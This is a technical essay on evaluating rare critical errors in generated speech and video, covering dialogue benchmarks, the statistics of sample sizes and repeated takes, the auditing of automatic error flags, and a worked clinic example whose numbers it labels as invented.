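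Nearly all the damage to the wording came at settings above 3.0. At 3.0, the model had already gained over 90% of the improvement in LSE-C, while cpCER had risen by only 0.011. Someone who needs exact lines could therefore use a setting of up to about 3 with this model, although the small test makes the precise limit uncertain. With the 720p model at 3.5, MOVA no longer has a lower cpCER than LTX-2.

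Ma and colleagues also describe a conflict between following the text and matching sound to picture, and cite MOVA's results as an example. They think part of the problem is the prediction made without the connections between sound and picture, which puts the model in a state unlike those it normally trains in. Their model instead learns neutral tokens to stand in for the missing sound or picture.

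### Failures in dialogue

*MTAVG-Bench* has the largest human check of spoken lines in generated video, using dialogues between several characters. Twenty annotators judged 1,000 videos from each of three commercial models before any failures were selected for the benchmark. The paper also gives results for two open models. The table shows the share of videos that passed each check and the average score from Gemini 3 Pro for the first check.

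| System | Right lines from the right speakers | Natural turn-taking | Gemini 3 Pro's score for lines and speakers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75% | 64% | 4.91 |
| Veo 3.1 | 61% | 72% | 4.81 |
| Wan 2.5 | 41% | 60% | 4.66 |
| LTX 2.3 | 24% | 19% | 4.48 |
| Ovi | 18% | 12% | 3.63 |

To pass the first check, a video must have no missing or extra lines, and each line must come from the right character in the right language. The second check covers interruptions, overlapping speech, skipped turns and sentences that stop halfway. Veo passed a check of speech quality in 90% of its videos, and Sora in 91%.

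Veo 3.1 has a speech score of 94.5 or more in *AVGen-Bench*, but 39% of its videos here have a fault in the lines or speakers. These results are compatible because all the videos here contain conversations, which give the model more chances to make a mistake, and because the check also fails videos in which the wrong character says the correct words. A high score on general prompts is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to generate scripted conversations.

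Extra speech can be especially hard to notice because it often fits the scene. In one video, a man said "Doesn't make it any less humiliating" where the script called for silence. A viewer without the script would probably assume this line was scripted. In another, a woman kept talking after the script had ended. Models may add speech to fill the time left in a fixed-length clip, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

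Gemini 3 Pro ranks the five systems in the same order as the annotators for lines and speakers, but it scores the weaker ones far too high. It gives LTX 2.3 an average of 4.48 out of 5, although only 24% of that system's videos passed. An average score and a pass rate measure different things, but the researchers also warn that the model's scores tend to be high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in *MultiRef-Compass* may be too high for the same reason.

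The annotators agreed only moderately about lines and speakers on the videos with failures, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 before experts settled the differences. But the gaps between Sora, Veo and Wan are large enough that a few disputed videos wouldn't change their ranking.

For films in which every word matters, it may be safer to create the audio first. A text-to-speech model reads each character's lines in a separate voice, the tester checks the recordings, and a video model animates the characters to match. Yu and colleagues note that talking avatars often work this way, with the audio fixed and the picture adapted to it. This keeps the video model from changing the words, but someone still has to check that the right character's mouth moves.

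### Text on the screen

A prompt may also supply words for signs, labels or captions, and a model that speaks accurately may not write them accurately. In *AVGen-Bench*, Kling 2.6 scored 89.6 for speech but only 14.5 for on-screen text. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on longer texts, using 300 prompts with 1,202 separate pieces of text. A vision-language model transcribes each sign or label without seeing the correct wording, and a program calculates a word error rate, capped at 100%. Wan 3.0 had the lowest rate, 25.0%, followed by Minimax H3 with 44.7% and Seedance 2.5 with 64.1%. Kling 3.0 had a rate of 97.9%, although it followed instructions about the scene and movement as well as Seedance did. These rates may understate the errors, because the transcript uses the moment when each text is clearest and the calculation counts at most five extra words or symbols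 per text. A sign that is correct for one second and garbled for the other nine can therefore get a perfect score. When the exact wording of a caption matters, it is safer to add it with editing software after the video is finished.

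## Measuring rare errors: sample size, audits and a full test

Suppose a speech model leaves out the word "not" in one message per thousand. Even if every text in the 1,088 English clips of Seed-TTS-Eval contained a "not", the model would make this mistake about once, which would add less than 0.01 percentage points to its WER. It would also have a 34% chance of not making the mistake at all during the test.

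The noise in an ordinary test is much larger than that. Saygili and colleagues scored their Turkish model on three takes (separate recordings) of each of 495 sentences, and they could not distinguish systems whose WERs differed by less than about 0.27 points. One missing word per thousand sentences would change the WER in that test by about 0.013 points. The 495 sentences also contain no digits, so extra takes would never reveal a misread price.

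### What a clean test rules out

If a model makes an error in a share p of clips and the clips are independent, the chance that n clips contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a test of n clips finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clips without an error. An error-free run on the 1,088 clips of Seed-TTS-Eval would only show that the rate is below about 0.28%.

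Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the resulting figure can be higher than the true frequency. Because the figure is an upper limit, a tester shouldn't report it as an estimate.

A single error raises the number of clips needed for a 0.1% limit from 3,000 to about 4,750, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. The tester has to fix the number of clips in advance. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.1% makes no errors in 3,000 clips about once in 20 attempts, so a tester who starts again after each failure will eventually get a pass. Even a model that makes an error in only one clip in 5,000 fails the zero-error test 45% of the time.

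The rule assumes that the checker notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a checker notices only a fraction r of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(rn). For example, if a speech recogniser hides half of the wrong words by correcting them in its transcript, r is 0.5, and 3,000 clips with no detected errors give an upper limit of 0.2%.

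False alarms cause a different problem, because any large sample will contain some flags even if every clip is correct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with this by adjusting the pass mark to the automatic checker's error rates. Suppose the tester allows errors in 0.1% of clips, and the checker detects 80% of real errors but also flags 1% of correct clips. A model exactly at the limit would then have about 1.08% of its clips flagged, and only one flag in 13 or 14 would be a real error. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead, the extra false flags would outnumber the real errors the checker caught. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that measuring a small false-positive rate precisely takes many checked negatives, in this case correct clips that people have listened to. For rates this low, it is simpler to have people check every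 flag.

### Comparing two models

Comparing two low error rates takes more clips than bounding one. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent clips per system is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good models. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size.

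| Error rates | Clips per system |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1,060 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

In the first row, the tester expects about 24 errors from one system and 47 from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests at least 1,000 questions for new language model benchmarks, but that figure comes from an example with a difference of three percentage points.

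Having both systems read the same texts can reduce the number of texts needed. Miller's version of the formula subtracts the variation that the two systems share. If the worse system also misreads half of the texts that the better one misreads, 15,700 texts are enough to tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. If it misreads all of them, 7,800 are enough.

Choosing harder texts helps more. A model can't drop a "not" from a text that has none, so including critical words in every text makes each clip more informative. If this raises the error rates to 1% and 2%, the test needs only 2,300 clips per system. The measured rates apply only to texts that contain such words.

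### Repeated takes are not new texts

Ten takes of one sentence are not ten independent clips, because whatever makes the sentence difficult affects all of them. Suppose a tester generates K takes of each of n texts, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two takes of the same text. The recordings are then worth about

nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent clips. With 1,000 texts and three takes each, that is 3,000 if errors occur at random (ρ = 0), 1,500 if ρ is 0.5, and only 1,000 if the same texts fail every time (ρ = 1).

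*Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) understates the upper limit on its failure rate because it counts takes instead of texts. The study generated three takes of each of 120 LibriSpeech texts. With two candidates per text, and a failure counted only if both were bad, three of the four models had no failures. The paper puts the upper limit at 3/360, or 0.8%, but it defines failure per text, so the sample size is 120 and the limit is 2.5%. For a harder set of 26 texts with six takes each, it gives 1.9%, but the limit per text is about 11%. Its definition of failure also covers only large faults: near-silence, early stops and transcripts with a WER above 50%.

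Still, their results show how repeated takes can help separate random errors from persistent ones. Single takes from one model, Llasa-1B, failed 5.8% of the time on the LibriSpeech texts, but no text failed twice. This fits random errors, since independent failures at that rate would produce an average of only 0.4 double failures among 120 texts. But only two of ten prompts with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist" came out right even once in three takes. Generating the recording again would therefore fix most of the failures on the LibriSpeech texts but few of those on rare words.

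The share of errors that persist across takes varies between models. Saygili and colleagues found that 70.3% of their model's word errors were in sentences that failed in all three takes, compared with 54.9% for a rival model, EMA Lightning. Using three recognisers, Borodin and colleagues found that F5-TTS got 0.63% of words wrong with one take and 0.22% wrong in all eight takes, so roughly a third of its errors seem to recur every time.

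An error can recur even when the voice is correct. Ten of the Turkish sentences failed in at least two of three takes for the researchers' model and for eight other voices. Those sentences account for 42 of the model's 128 word errors, and the most likely cause is the recogniser or the scoring. By contrast, Whisper transcribed "Çorbanın" as "Şorbanın" in all three takes from the model and in none of 24 takes from other systems, so that error probably comes from the voice.

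Language models show a similar pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) grouped easy questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries at each variant, they got all 16 answers right for an average of only 85.8% of families. If 3% of answers were wrong at random, the figure would be about 61%, so the errors must cluster in certain families. A speech test can similarly report the share of texts that the voice reads correctly in every take.

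Different kinds of repetition answer different questions:

| What the tester repeats | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Transcribing the same clip | Whether the recogniser gives stable results |
| Generating the same text | Whether an error is random or recurs |
| The same text with one critical word changed | Whether the error depends on that word |
| The test with new texts | How often errors occur across messages |

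The first kind takes little effort and can be informative. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), Gemini transcribed oral-history recordings several times with the same prompt. Results were unstable on two of the four recordings in this check, with WERs for single transcripts ranging from 39% to 525%.

For the same reason, an interval should treat the text as the unit, or the whole family if the texts are variants of each other. A bootstrap draws texts at random with replacement, keeps all the takes of each, and recalculates the score. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. This method fails when there are no errors, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. Borodin and colleagues then use an exact upper limit instead. F5-TTS made no confirmed errors on 7,889 common words,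 for which they give a limit of 0.05%.

### Auditing an automatic flag

Having people listen to 23,500 clips per system is too expensive, so most tests rely on an automatic flag and have people check a sample. Baroudi and colleagues did this for their duration rule, which flags unusually long clips. Two of them listened to 100 flagged clips and 100 unflagged ones, and found 54 hallucinations in the first group and three in the second. They report a recall (the share of all real errors that the flag catches) of 54/57, or 94.7%.

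That figure holds only for a sample in which half the clips are flagged. In normal output, flagged clips are rare, and the few errors among unflagged clips apply to a far larger group. If the rule flags 4% of clips, about its rate for Qwen3-TTS with a transcript, the audit implies the following for 10,000 clips:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a hallucination in the audit | 54% | 3% |
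| Clips | 400 | 9,600 |
| Expected hallucinations | 216 | 288 |

The rule therefore catches 216 of 504 hallucinations, a recall of 43%. In general, if f is the share of clips flagged, and a and b are the shares of flagged and unflagged clips with a real error,

recall = fa / [fa + (1 − f)b]

The 43% is very uncertain because it depends on just three clips. The 95% interval for 3 in 100 runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, or 60 to 818 missed hallucinations. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 78%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 54%. The audit also combined several systems and kinds of speech, so the proportions may differ for any one of them.

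Baroudi and colleagues conclude that the flagged rates overestimate how often the systems hallucinate, but their audit doesn't support this at a flag rate of 4%. At that rate, an estimated 288 missed hallucinations outnumber the 184 false alarms, which puts the estimated true rate at 5.0%. The sample contained so few misses that the true rate could be above or below 4%.

Comparisons between systems also change. Qwen3-TTS has flag rates of 4.1% with a transcript and 2.5% without one, a ratio of 1.6. If the audit's proportions hold in both modes, the estimated hallucination rates are 5.1% and 4.3%, a ratio of only 1.2. The mode with fewer flags could even have the higher hallucination rate if its unflagged clips contain more errors than the other mode's.

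*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for products in online shops, applies this kind of reweighting. The researchers first counted errors only where an AI panel disagreed with a label, which gave an error rate of 7.4%. Experts then checked some of the labels the panel had accepted and found errors in about 2.4% of them. Accepted labels made up 88.9% of the total, so the overall error rate rose to 9.5%.

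Most of the listening should therefore go to unflagged clips. To show that the duration rule catches at least 90% of hallucinations at a 4% flag rate, a tester would have to listen to about 1,200 unflagged clips and find no errors. Even a deliberate search for positive cases can find too few. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged cases per benchmark, struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, and had wide intervals for the share of violations its scanner caught.

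### A complete protocol

A test of critical errors can combine these methods as follows.

1. Before generating any audio, fix the highest acceptable error rate, the number of texts, the rules for critical words and the acceptable readings of each. Write new texts that resemble the real messages, with critical words in every one.
2. Generate one take of each text for the main estimate. For a few hundred additional texts, write a near-twin that differs in one critical word, and generate several takes of both.
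3. Log refusals, silent clips and words removed by a content filter separately from reading errors. Record the model version, the settings and the date.
4. Transcribe every clip with two recognisers from unrelated families, neither of which helped to train the voice or select its recordings.
5. Have a person read several hundred of the texts aloud, and put those recordings through the same steps.
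6. Flag a clip if either transcript has a wrong, missing or added critical word, or if its duration is unusual.
7. Have people listen to every flagged clip and to a random share of the rest, without telling them which is which.
8. Report WER and critical-word errors, both with intervals, and the results for single takes even if the product picks the best of several.

The near-twins in step 2 help to distinguish the voice's errors from the recogniser's. One text might be "Take fifteen milligrams of the syrup with breakfast" and its twin "Take fifty milligrams of the syrup with breakfast". The context is the same in both, so a recogniser can't get both right without using the sound. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" both times, listening to the second clip shows whether the voice or the recogniser got it wrong.

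Separate logs matter because the score alone doesn't show that clips are missing. For one mode of OmniVoice, Rahman received audio for 195 of 200 Pashto texts, and a recogniser returned no usable transcript for two of those. The published WER covers the remaining 193, and Rahman reports the missing clips next to it.

The best recogniser for step 4 may not be the one with the lowest WER. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 18 recogniser configurations on speech containing values that software needs exactly, such as dosages, names and web addresses. The best configuration by WER had a rate of 4.3%. Another had a WER 1.5 percentage points higher, but its share of segments with every value right was 18.3 percentage points higher.

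Listeners make mistakes too. Bamgbose and colleagues had people judge 741 synthetic clips with deliberate faults of many kinds, and most listeners heard no fault in 32.3% of them. For clips with wrong speech sounds, the figure was 21.2%. Some faults may not have come through in the audio, so these figures probably overstate how much people miss. The false-alarm rate on clean clips was 3.5%. A tester can measure both misses and false alarms by mixing clips with known errors and the human recordings from step 5 into the clips that people hear.

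### A worked example with invented numbers

A clinic wants a voice for its reminders and medicine instructions, and will accept a wrong critical word in at most one message per thousand. It tests two voices on 10,000 messages of about 20 words, each with three critical items. All numbers below are invented, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Voice A | Voice B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages requested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
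| No audio returned | 0 | 60 |
| Word removed by a filter | 0 | 20 |
| Clips scored | 10,000 | 9,920 |
| WER | 1.2% (1.1–1.3%) | 1.5% (1.4–1.6%) |
| Flagged clips, all heard | 500 | 500 |
| Critical errors among them | 45 | 12 |
| Unflagged clips heard | 4,750 | 4,710 |
| Critical errors among them | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated messages with a critical error | 51, or 0.51% (0.38–0.70%) | 14, or 0.14% (0.08–0.27%) |
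| Critical-word error rate | 0.17% (0.13–0.23%) | 0.05% (0.03–0.09%) |

The listeners heard half of the unflagged clips, so each error they found there counts twice. For voice A, the estimate is 45 + 2 × 3 = 51 messages. Each of these messages has one wrong item, so the critical-word error rate is 51 out of 30,000 items. The intervals combine the uncertainty of both counts, and the doubled count contributes a lot even though it is small.

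Voice A has the lower WER but makes more than three times as many critical errors, and the intervals don't overlap on either measure. Voice A clearly exceeds the clinic's limit of 0.1%. Voice B's interval includes 0.1%, so the test can't show whether it meets the limit.

The clinic also had a nurse read 500 of the messages aloud. These recordings had a WER of 1.4% (1.1–1.7%), and the recognisers flagged 22 of them (4.4%), although the nurse made no critical errors. This fits the finding that most of the voices' flags were false alarms. Voice A's slightly lower WER doesn't show that it reads better than the nurse.

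The clinic had each voice read both texts in 200 near-twin pairs five times, and people listened to all 2,000 clips from each voice. Voice A misread the same six texts in all five takes. All six had "fifteen" before "milligrams", and the voice read their twins with "fifty" correctly. The clinic could try rewriting the number, perhaps as "one five". Voice B misread nine texts, each in only one take, so a second take would usually be correct if a checker noticed the error. The clinic leaves these pairs out of the main error rates because they are designed to be difficult.

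At about eight seconds per clip, one listener needs around 16 hours for each voice, and spends most of that time on clips that the recognisers passed.

If the clinic had added the refusals and filtered words to the reading errors, voice B would have had 94 failed messages and voice A 51. But software can detect the 60 missing clips and send those patients a text message instead, whereas a patient who hears the wrong dose gets no warning.
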